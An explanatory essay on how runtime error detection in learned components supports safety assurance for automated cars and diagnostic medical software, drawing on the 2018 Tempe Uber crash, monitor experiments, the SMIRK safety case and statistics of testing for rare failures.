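# Detecting model errors in autonomous vehicles and medical devices: its role in safety assurance

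## Learned components, their errors and what assurance has to show

A learned component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour developers fitted to data instead of writing it as rules. Automated cars use learned components to find pedestrians, vehicles and lane markings in camera images, and some medical devices use them to look for tumours, bleeding or blocked arteries in scans. Engineers have no alternative for some of these tasks. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of detecting pedestrians in a colour image, which only machine learning can do for a car in open traffic.

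Learned components also make errors that ordinary engineering does not remove. Ferreira and colleagues attribute this to four properties. The component learned from examples, so there is no full specification to check it against. Engineers cannot easily trace why it gave a particular output. The range of possible images is too large to test every condition the system will meet. Its confidence scores are a poor guide to whether it is right, since a network can assign high confidence to a wrong output. Safety engineers therefore ask whether a system can be acceptably safe even if one of its components is sometimes wrong, provided that something or someone detects the error in time.

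### One camera frame and one scan

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the work of an autonomous system into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. In a car's sensing stage, a camera takes a frame while radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) record the same scene. Perception software then turns the raw data into a list of objects, each with a box, a label such as "pedestrian" and a position. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames to estimate each object's speed and heading. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. The planner chooses a path and speed that avoid those positions. Controllers convert the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the cycle repeats with the next frame.

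The learned components are in the middle of this chain, in the understand and decide stages. Perception is the typical example. Prediction and planning often mix learned parts with hand-written rules, while low-level control is mostly conventional engineering. The order matters for safety because each stage works from the output of the one before. A planner that receives a list of objects has no other view of the street, so it plans as if a pedestrian missing from the list were not there.

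A diagnostic device has a shorter chain. For example, stroke-detection software uses a neural network to convert a patient's head scan into a score between 0 and 1 for a blocked artery. The manufacturer has fixed a threshold in advance. If the threshold is 0.5 (the numbers here are invented), a score of 0.62 moves the case to the top of the radiologist's worklist, and a score of 0.41 leaves it in its ordinary place. A clinician then reads the scan and decides on treatment. Only the score comes from a learned component. The threshold is a rule, and a manufacturer who lowers it will catch more strokes but also send clinicians more false positives.

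### Error, fault, insufficiency, hazard and harm

A model error is an output of a learned component that is wrong for the given case, whether or not harm follows. For example, the perception network might draw the box around a distant parked car half a metre too far to the left. This error does no harm because the planned path runs nowhere near the parked car, and later frames will probably correct the box. If the same network misses a pedestrian stepping off the kerb just ahead, the car fails to brake for a person, yet a simple count of errors would give both mistakes the same weight.

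That last state is a hazard, meaning a state of the whole system that can lead to harm (injury or damage). A hazard does not always lead to harm. In *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), guidance from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on electrical and electronic failures in cars, the outcome depends on whether anyone is exposed to the hazard and whether the people involved can still control the situation. It gives the example of a car that bucks as it starts to cross an intersection. The same jerk would hurt nobody in an empty car park.

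Medical software can also produce false positives and false negatives, and which is worse depends on what people do with the output. If the stroke software flags a healthy patient, a radiologist usually loses a few minutes checking the result. If it misses a stroke, treatment may start too late. But false positives can do more harm than wasting a radiologist's time. Guidance from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, lists psychological injury, unnecessary invasive tests or treatment, and a shortened life among the possible harms from wrong outputs (*Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk*, 2025).

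The two fields also use the word "hazard" differently. Software seldom injures a patient directly, although it can when it controls something physical, such as drug delivery. For most diagnostic software, IMDRF treats late, unsuitable or wrong information as a hazard in itself. According to *Hazard and hazardous situation*, a guide from the consultancy Johner Institute, many companies prefer a narrower definition, in which wrong information is one link in a chain of causes and the hazard is the last link before someone is in danger. The narrower definition fits the comparison with cars better. If a model gives a score of 0.41 to a patient with a blocked artery, that score is the model error, and the hazard is that the patient is lying untreated in a corridor with nobody alerted.

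Model errors are also distinct from faults. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, which reproduces the vehicle standard's wording, defines a fault as an "abnormal condition that can cause an element or an item to fail". Faults include software bugs and hardware faults, such as a broken camera cable or a dead row of detector elements that leaves a stripe across every scan. In ISO's description, a fault leads to an error and the error leads to a failure, so "error" there covers any wrong internal state, which is broader than "model error".

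A functional insufficiency is a design limit that produces a wrong output although nothing is broken. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) deals with this kind of risk. Its 2021 draft explicitly mentions machine learning and divides insufficiencies into gaps in the specification and limits of performance. A car that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because nobody specified it has a specification gap. A network that learned from scans of adults and misreads a child's has reached a performance limit. As a rough test, replacing every part with a new, identical one would remove a hardware fault but not an insufficiency. ISO accepts that insufficiencies could be called a kind of systematic fault, but keeps them separate because the remedies are different.

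Most model errors come from insufficiencies, though faults can cause them too, as when a loose mounting blurs the camera image. So a check for broken parts can pass a system that is about to make a serious model error. A fatal crash in 2018 shows how this can happen.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was running an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains a timeline from the car's records, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* gives more detail on the design and on what Uber changed afterwards.

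| Seconds before impact | Label for the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
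| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; software registers an emergency |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alarm sounds |

The pattern in the right-hand column came from how the software predicted movement. It combined an object's previously tracked positions with a goal typical of the object's class. The software normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. The sensors followed the woman the whole time as she walked steadily across the road, but with each new label the software lost the positions that showed she was crossing. NTSB found that the system never labelled her as a pedestrian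 and that its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Every label in the table was wrong and so was a model error by the definition above, although "bicycle" was arguably excusable because she was pushing one. A wrong label need not endanger anyone, since a car that brakes for a "bicycle" crossing its lane also avoids hitting the person beside it. The outputs that mattered were the predicted paths, which were wrong because of two features of the design: a rule about label changes and the lack of any provision for jaywalkers. In ISO's terms this was an insufficiency of specification, and an object whose label kept changing was enough to trigger it. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

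It is harder to determine when the error became a hazard. The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but the hazard began earlier. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. At about 20 metres per second (44.6 miles per hour), braking then takes 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, and the car needs roughly 42 metres to stop. The car was that far from the collision point about 2.1 seconds before impact, while its software was predicting a bicycle that would stay in the next lane. A hazard existed by then at the latest, almost a second before the software registered one. The true deadline for braking was somewhat later, because slowing down without stopping would have given the woman time to get clear. The hazard could also be dated from the first wrong path prediction, 5.2 seconds before impact,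 but a correct prediction in any of the following frames would still have ended it harmlessly.

After registering the emergency, the car held back braking for one second to let the software check the danger and the operator take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and for that case the design called only for an alarm and a gradual slowdown. The operator had been looking down towards where she had put her phone, and looked up about one second before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

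The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking system active. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these are best-case figures.

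Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, removed the one-second pause and left Volvo's braking switched on. Uber told NTSB that when it replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version, the software labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is good evidence that the insufficiency could be repaired, but weak evidence about other insufficiencies, because it comes from the company's own simulation of a case it had already studied closely.

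### Who is driving and who is reading

The Uber system was designed to drive a mapped route without help, but during tests its safety depended on a person watching the road. Engineers describe such differences using the six levels, from 0 to 5, in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out that the levels apply to features, not whole vehicles, because a driver can switch a feature off or take the car somewhere the feature does not work.

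At Levels 0 to 2 a person is driving. A Level 0 feature warns or intervenes briefly, as automatic emergency braking does. A Level 1 feature keeps the car in its lane or controls its distance from the car ahead, and a Level 2 feature does both together. SAE (2022) states in a chart that at these levels you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals". From Level 3 upwards the feature performs the complete driving task. With a Level 3 feature, such as one for traffic jams, the person must take over when the feature requests it. Level 4 and 5 features do not ask the person to take over. A local driverless taxi is a Level 4 service, and a Level 5 feature would drive everywhere in all conditions.

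For model errors, the important distinction is whether a person is supervising the system. If a Level 2 feature misses a pedestrian, the driver is responsible for seeing the pedestrian and braking. Nobody on board a driverless taxi has that duty, so the system itself has to recognise that something is wrong and bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. Supervision works only if the supervisor pays attention. In Tempe, the operator spent 34 percent of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console.

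Medical software also varies in autonomy, and IMDRF distinguishes four degrees. With non-autonomous software, a clinician considers the output and then decides. Supervised software acts without approval while a person watches and can stop it. Conditionally autonomous software acts alone in some cases, for example by filtering out normal findings and sending only abnormal ones to a clinician. Fully autonomous software affects care without user intervention. If stroke software were conditionally autonomous in this way, clinicians would see every false positive and could correct it, but they would not see the strokes that the software missed.

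### What an assurance case claims

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, not that it makes no errors. Engineers start from requirements on the whole system, such as that a car must not hit pedestrians. Hodge and colleagues describe how engineers then work out what each learned component could contribute to a hazard and derive requirements for that component.

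"Acceptably" refers to risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. AAMI's *Medical devices—Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), the American edition of the international standard, requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. For vehicles, ISO gives the example of deriving a tolerable accident rate per kilometre from traffic statistics.

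IMDRF finds no broad consensus on how to quantify the probability that software fails, and suggests setting it to 1 and estimating the risk from the other factors. A safety argument that follows this advice assumes that the error will occur, so it depends mainly on who or what catches the error, how quickly, and how much damage the error does if it isn't caught.

The "stated use" of an automated vehicle is its operational design domain, the conditions under which engineers designed the system to work. In Tempe, the domain covered mapped urban and rural roads at speeds up to 45 miles per hour, and excluded highways and heavy rain or snow. The crash happened within this domain, which included darkness and, whether or not anyone had written this down, people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber's cars had covered that route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they occasionally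 met pedestrians crossing mid-block.

The counterpart for a medical device is its intended use. IMDRF lists seven elements of it: the medical purpose, the disease or condition, the patients, the users, the setting, the contraindications, and the function of the software, including its inputs, its outputs and their place in the clinical workflow. By IMDRF's reasoning, stroke software for radiologists in a specialist hospital and the same code for general practitioners are two different devices, because the context of use differs. Evidence for the hospital version does not automatically apply to the version for general practitioners.

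A system can also meet inputs that are inside its domain but that its network has not learned. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have had too few training examples for the network to learn it. The network may also fail on a sign that was in its training data, because the settings that gave the best overall score left that sign unlearned. An assurance case has to cover both kinds of failure on European signs, since the car will meet those signs on roads where it is permitted to drive. Ferreira and colleagues stress that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones produce errors, so unfamiliarity alone does not show whether the network will make an error.

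### Three chances to catch an error

Developers can catch errors before release by testing the network on data held back from training and having independent testers probe its limits. If the network falls short, the team collects more data or revises the requirements. For vehicles, ISO adds simulation and long-term road tests. This is the best time to find an error, because nobody has yet been in danger. Uber had this chance before the Tempe crash. The company's training prepared operators for jaywalkers, so it knew about them, but its software had no provision for them.

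The next chance to catch an error comes during use. A runtime monitor (a mechanism that checks the learned component and raises an alarm when its output should not be trusted), a driver or a clinician has to detect that an output is wrong in time for a fallback such as braking or a second reading. In Tempe the time available was 5.6 seconds at most. The changing labels were a sign that perception was failing, but the software responded to each change only by discarding the object's history. There is more time after a missed stroke, but someone needs a reason to look at the scan again.

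Errors that both miss may still appear later in field data, such as crash reports, complaints, or diagnoses that contradict the score. AAMI requires manufacturers to monitor throughout the device's life whether their risk controls work. Field data can also reveal drift, a change after release in the patients, the roads or the relationship between input and correct answer, which no test before release could have contained. This evidence comes too late for the person the error has already harmed, and it protects others only if somebody compares the outputs with what later proved true.

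## The argument from error detection to safe operation

Some hazardous errors will get past any testing before release, so the case for using a learned component depends on catching them in operation. That argument has six premises. The first explains why a system needs error detection, and the conclusion fails if any of the other five is false.

### Six premises and the objections to them

1. Hazardous errors remain after testing. Hardly anyone disputes this, but it is too vague to use. The rest of the argument needs an actual error rate, and tests can seldom measure a rate as low as a car or a medical device needs.

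2. A runtime monitor flags most of these errors. The trouble is that monitors usually measure something else, such as how unfamiliar an image looks or how confident the network is. A network can be confidently wrong about a scan that looks perfectly ordinary, and then the monitor has nothing to react to.

3. The monitor flags them in time. An alarm that comes after the last moment for braking is useless, like the one that sounded 0.2 seconds before impact in Tempe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots in general, recommends that developers fix a response and a deadline in advance for every condition they monitor.

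4. The response to the alarm is safe. Sometimes no safe response exists. Another vehicle may run into a car that stops in a motorway lane, and a clinician who receives a flagged scan may misread it too.

5. False alarms do not cost more than the true alarms save. Correct outputs vastly outnumber hazardous errors, so even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Designers may then weaken the response, as Uber did when it made its car wait a second before braking.

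6. Developers have evidence for all of this in the conditions of use. In a test they know the right answer for every image, but on the road nobody supplies it. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, point out that a car approaching a crosswalk cannot directly measure its own probability of missing a pedestrian. Engineers have to use proxies, such as the network's uncertainty estimates, the weather, the time of day and the car's speed, and then need separate evidence that the proxies track the errors.

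### The residual rate

The premises combine into one formula:

residual rate = error rate × (1 − coverage × success of the response) + harm from false alarms

The error rate is the number of hazardous model errors per hour without any monitoring. Coverage is the share of those errors that the monitor flags in time to act, so a late alarm counts as a miss. The success of the response is the share of flagged errors for which the fallback prevents the hazard. The last term is the number of false alarms per hour multiplied by the chance that responding to one creates a comparable hazard.

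Suppose a car's perception makes one hazardous error per 1,000 hours, and the target is one per 10 million hours. (All the numbers in this part are invented.) Then at most 1 error in 10,000 may go unhandled, so the monitor's coverage times the response's success rate must be at least 0.9999, even if false alarms do no harm. A monitor that catches 99% of errors, combined with a response that always works, leaves one error per 100,000 hours, which is 100 times the target rate. A perfect monitor with a response that works 99.9% of the time still leaves 10 times the target rate.

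Now suppose that the monitor misses 10% of the hazardous errors because it shares a blind spot with the model. Even if the monitor catches every other error and the response never fails, the best attainable rate is one per 10,000 hours, which is 1,000 times the target. The system could meet the target only if the shared blind spot covered no more than 0.01% of the hazardous errors.

The false alarm term alone can also exceed the target. A network that processes 10 camera frames per second produces 36,000 outputs an hour. If the monitor wrongly flags one correct frame in 10,000, the car gets about 3.6 false alarms an hour. If the car brakes hard each time, and this causes a serious rear-end collision once in a million times, false alarms add 3.6 collisions per million hours, or 36 times the target. Developers could require several suspicious frames in a row before the car brakes, but this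 would also delay true alarms.

The same formula works for a medical device, per year or per scan. Suppose a hospital's stroke software would miss 20 strokes a year in 10,000 scans. If a monitor flags 80% of the misses and clinicians correct 90% of the flagged ones, 5.6 missed strokes remain. With a false alarm rate of 5%, clinicians would also have to recheck about 500 scans that the software read correctly to find the 16 flagged errors. This might well be worthwhile, but only if clinicians still check flagged scans carefully after hundreds of false alarms.

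Most detectors output a score, and developers choose the threshold at which it triggers an alarm, so they can trade one term of the formula against the other. *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) uses a curve of this trade-off to connect a detector to safety requirements. With a stricter threshold, the system accepts fewer inputs, ideally with fewer errors among them. (Henriksson calls the accepted share "coverage", which differs from coverage in the formula.) Hodge and colleagues also want measurable requirements, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a stated detection rate, rather than a specification that just asks for "a robust OOD detector".

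### Why independence is the weak point

Two independent checks that each miss 1% of errors would together miss only 1 in 10,000. But this multiplication is valid only if the errors that one check misses are no harder than average for the other to catch, and there are many reasons why they would be harder. A learned monitor often uses the same camera, training images and labels as the model. Developers who forgot to collect pictures of people in wheelchairs for the model probably forgot them for the monitor too. And if fog has hidden a pedestrian from the camera, no further processing of that image will reveal the pedestrian.

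Coverage, strictly defined, already accounts for this problem because it is a share of the model's own hazardous errors. It is a mistake to take the figure from another source, such as a test of how well the monitor recognises strange images in general, and then multiply as if the model's errors and the monitor's misses were unrelated.

How closely an error detector's performance is tied to the model's depends partly on the detector's design. Hodge and colleagues distinguish filters, which are part of the model and use its internal features, from wrappers, which are separate algorithms around it. Filters are efficient, but their performance is tightly coupled to the model's. Wrappers can be more independent of the model, but they need extra computation and often work with only one model.

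In an aviation experiment reported in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues trained a network to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. They then added three monitors. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted approach path. Another checked whether four simple properties of the image, such as brightness, were in the range of the training data. The third compared the network's internal values with those it had produced for correct detections.

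Each monitor alone caught only 20 to 23% of the errors. Together they caught 48%, which cut the share of images with an unflagged error from 20.2% to 10.5%. That share would have been about 10.0% if their misses had been entirely unrelated, so the three monitors were close to independent on these images and missed many errors because each was weak. At this strength, it would take around 40 fully independent monitors to let through only 1 error in 10,000, and together they would reject practically every image. The three monitors already rejected 31.1% of all images even though the network had got them right. Dario and colleagues conclude that this availability is too low for safety-critical use.

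The monitors did much worse when the images were poor. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the monitor that read its internal values correctly flagged errors on only 4.7% of images. Dario and colleagues explain that this kind of monitor is tied to the model, so the same disturbances affect both. The monitor that checked image properties missed no errors under this noise, but only because it rejected every image. It did miss errors under medium frosted blur, where the network was wrong on 38.6% of images and the two monitors together left errors unflagged on 27.5% of images.

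These figures count errors in single images under a strict standard for how well the box must fit the runway, so many of the errors would not endanger an aircraft. They are better evidence about how monitors fail together than about how often a landing would go wrong.

### Who monitors the monitor?

If the monitor is a neural network, every reason to distrust the model also applies to the monitor. It would then seem to need its own monitor, which would need another, and so on. Monitors that don't use machine learning can also fail. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists incomplete coverage, stale information, wrong thresholds, interrupted service and too many alerts among the causes, and recommends that developers specify what happens when a monitor fails.

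One way to stop this regress is to use a monitor simple enough to verify by ordinary means. Dario and colleagues note that most monitors of the operational design domain consist of fixed rules, which engineers can verify and certify. Their position check, for example, needs only the aircraft's navigation data and a table of limits. However, fixed rules catch only the errors that somebody could describe in advance. The position check cannot detect noise in the image, because noise does not change the aircraft's position.

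A monitor can also use different sensors from the system it checks. Radar is not affected by the glare that can blind a camera, so it has a better chance of catching what the camera missed, even if neither sensor is very reliable. This is probably the best general protection against shared blind spots, but it works only to the extent that the two channels stay separate. In Tempe, radar and lidar fed the same prediction software, and its errors undid the benefit of having two sensors.

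The remaining option is for developers to claim less about what the system can do safely on its own. If a car drives only in clear daylight and its perception makes one hazardous error per 100,000 hours, the monitor and response can let through 1 in 100 of those errors and still meet the target of one per 10 million hours. A claim that they handle 99% of hazardous errors is much easier to support with evidence than a claim of 99.99%. Developers can also leave some of the responsibility with a driver or clinician, but the assurance case must then show that this person will notice the error.

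I would not expect any of these replies to get 0.9999 out of a single learned monitor.

### SMIRK, from top claim to evidence

Complete assurance cases for learned components are rarely public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. The code, data and argument are all open, so a reader can trace each claim to the test results.

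They built the safety case with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. AMLAS has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Developers produce 34 artefacts, from a description of the system to a log of its erroneous behaviour, and each stage has its own argument that forms part of the overall case. Such methods fill a gap in the older vehicle standard on functional safety. According to Henriksson, about two-thirds of the software techniques it lists for the highest risk class do not apply to machine learning or need adapting. In one of these techniques, fault injection, engineers corrupt a variable in ordinary software to test its robustness, but they learn very little from corrupting one of a network's several million weights.

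In SMIRK, a radar first looks for objects on a collision course. When the time to collision falls below 4 seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an out-of-distribution detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a few rules check that the object is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. The car brakes only if the detection passes these checks. The out-of-distribution detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, and it usually rebuilds them badly when they are unlike its training data.

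The top claim of the case is that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements within the operational design domain. This domain covers only a rural road in clear daylight, with a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian. The claim rests on the stated assumption that engineers correctly derived the component's requirements from those of the whole system.

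At system level, SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It can fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking hard for something else, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. They rate a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake but can do almost nothing about ghost braking. The component therefore has to recognise pedestrians and reject inputs that do not resemble its training data. Numerical limits make these requirements testable. For example, the component may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and may produce false positives in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres.

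The argument then branches into claims about the data, the training, the verification and the deployment, each with its own evidence:

- For the data, scripts generated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones. The team kept different figures for training and for verification, so the network first met the businesswoman, the child and the construction worker in the final test.
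- For the training, a log records why the team chose this network and its settings, and a test on separate images checks the result.
- For the verification, engineers from a company that had no part in building the model tested it on 208,884 images.
- For the deployment, the complete system ran through 38 simulated scenarios. It braked for all 25 pedestrians at the first possible moment and avoided 23 of the collisions. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which had barely slowed when it hit. SMIRK never braked for any of the 13 other objects.

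The deployment branch also contains the claims about detection, that SMIRK monitors erroneous inputs and outputs sufficiently and that its response to them is acceptable. SMIRK responds by leaving control with the driver and not braking.

On the verification images within 80 metres, the network alone produced 330 false positives, about twice the permitted rate. About half of these were badly fitting boxes around children, for whom braking would have been right. The detector reduced the false positives to 23, and without it the safety case would have failed. But the detector also rejected many real pedestrians, which raised the number of misses from 210 to 2,972. Within 50 metres, the component missed about 3.2% of pedestrians, still below the limit of 7%, so it passed.

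The breakdown by distance and person is more worrying than the total. All the additional misses were within 50 metres, and 92% were of the construction worker. After the detector rejects an object once, SMIRK also keeps treating it as an anomaly, so one false alarm can switch off emergency braking for that person for the rest of the encounter. This did not happen in any of the 25 simulated scenarios, including the four with the construction worker.

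The detector runs only after the network has found a pedestrian, so its coverage of missed pedestrians is zero by design. For that hazard, the safety case relies on the network's low miss rate and on the driver. SMIRK therefore supports the argument from detection only for ghost braking. None of its numerical limits is a rate per hour, so they cannot be used directly in the formula. Borg and colleagues say nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. SMIRK is useful because it shows how much work even a tiny domain requires, and where a detector can do damage even when every requirement is met.

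### Updating the case during operation

SMIRK's evidence dates from before release, and newer work treats such evidence as an estimate that developers keep revising. Schubert and colleagues describe safety performance indicators, measurable quantities that engineers attach to individual claims in an assurance case to check during operation whether the assumptions still hold. Other researchers call a case that they continuously re-evaluate this way a dynamic assurance case.

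Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, give a method for updating the failure estimates themselves. The data can come from shadow mode, in which a component runs in the vehicle and engineers record its outputs but the vehicle does not act on them. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as fog at dusk, and count successes and failures separately in each. Without prior knowledge, the estimated chance of success in a situation is

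(successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

The estimate for each situation starts at one half and moves towards the observed share as data accumulate. Its remaining uncertainty is 2 / (trials + 2). If the vehicle is 80% sure that it is raining, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. The method then combines the estimates into an overall figure, weighting each situation by how often it occurs.

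Herd and colleagues tried this with an object detector on a large set of driving images. The detector found about 65% of the 24,650 people in them. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 out of 22, which gives an estimated detection rate of 0.25 with a high uncertainty of 0.083. A single figure for all conditions would not show this. Their overall estimate is also 65%, but its uncertainty is 21 times that of the simple pooled figure because it accounts for how little is known about the rare situations. Engineers could respond by excluding fog from the operating domain or by collecting more data in fog.

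The same counting could in principle apply to a monitor, with each hazardous error as a trial and each timely alarm as a success. But by this formula, an estimated coverage of 0.9999 requires about 10,000 consecutive hazardous errors, all flagged in time. At one such error per 1,000 hours, that would take 10 million hours of driving, and this figure holds only if all situations are treated as one category.

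The method has other limits, most of which Herd and colleagues acknowledge. It gives old and new observations equal weight, so after drift the estimate can be wrong while its uncertainty stays low. It counts a missed pedestrian far away as much as one directly in front of the car. If the weather is mislabelled, observations are assigned to the wrong situation, and every added condition multiplies the number of situations that need data. The method also leaves out situations that nobody thought of. So far they have tested it on one component at a time and with images that people had already labelled, whereas in a vehicle on the road, somebody would first have to find out which outputs were wrong.

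## What tests and safety records can show about rare errors

Developers can try to measure the error rate in the residual-rate formula by testing. Testing works much better for a device that misses one tumour in twenty than for a car that kills someone once in a hundred million miles.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a component fails with the same probability p in every trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it did get through them all, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

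(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but can't tell from the test whether it is just below that limit or a thousand times lower.

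By this rule, showing that a system meets the invented target of one hazardous error per 10 million hours requires 30 million hours without such an error. A thousand cars driving day and night would need almost three and a half years. The trials also have to resemble real use, and thousands of successive frames of the same empty street count as little more than one trial.

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the US research institute RAND. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would need more than 12 years to drive that far.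 *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014, so the required distance has hardly changed. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

Diagnostic devices make errors often enough for a study to give a usable error rate. Suppose a study includes 100 patients with cancer and the software finds 95 of the cancers. The 95% confidence interval for its detection rate, by Wilson's method, runs from about 89% to 98%, which corresponds to missing between 2 and 11 cancers in every 100.

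If 20 of the 100 patients had dense breast tissue and the software found 19 of their cancers, its detection rate for them would again be 95%, but the interval would widen to about 76% to 99%. The software could then be missing almost a quarter of cancers in these patients. Even if it had found all 20, its miss rate could still be as high as 14%. (The rule of three gives 15% because it slightly overestimates the limit when there are so few cases.) To show a miss rate below 5% in this group, the study would need about 60 such cancers and no misses. If 5 in 1,000 people screened have cancer and a fifth of those with cancer have dense tissue, the study would have to screen 60,000 people.

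### Updates and prior knowledge

The rule of three also assumes that the component stays the same, so strictly, the count of failure-free miles restarts at zero with every update. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests behind a reliability claim to be run on the software version that the claim covers. Retraining a network can change all of its weights, so a version that recognises cyclists better may be worse at something else.

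However, few engineers would treat a slightly changed version as completely unknown. Bayesian statistics can include what they already know by starting from a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the test, and updating it with the results. But nobody knows the whole distribution. An engineer might be able to defend only a statement such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000", and infinitely many priors fit that statement. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applies conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the prior that fits the statement but gives the least confidence in the final claim.

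For a record without failures, this prior is easy to find. Let θ be the engineer's confidence that the failure rate is at most g, and let p be the higher rate that the test should rule out. The most pessimistic prior puts all of θ exactly at g and the rest just above p, where the claim is false but a clean record is still as likely as possible. After n failure-free miles, the confidence that the rate is at most p is

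θe⁻ⁿᵍ / (θe⁻ⁿᵍ + (1 − θ)e⁻ⁿᵖ)

Human drivers have a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If an engineer starts out 90% sure that the car is ten times safer than that, 76 million miles without a death raise the engineer's confidence that it is no worse than human drivers to 95%. If the engineer starts out only 50% sure, reaching 95% takes 300 million miles without a death, which is more than the rule of three requires.

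Prior knowledge can make the required test distance feasible, but only for someone who already has good reason to believe most of the claim. Deaths during the test also cancel much of this reduction in distance. In another RAND example, showing that a vehicle is 20% better than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles, with 43 deaths expected over that distance. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) recalculated the distance for 43 deaths and for a single death, using classical statistics, conservative Bayesian inference and two standard priors, and found it prohibitively long in every case.

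When a system is updated, the engineer's prior has to include a judgement about the change. Miles driven on the old version can show that it was good, but other evidence has to show that the new version is no worse. Most of that evidence comes from deliberately looking for errors.

### Looking for errors before release

In scenario-based simulation, developers put the software into situations such as a car cutting in or a child running out, and vary the speeds and distances. This finds failures in situations that somebody thought of. It does not measure how often those failures would happen on the road, because the developers chose the situations.

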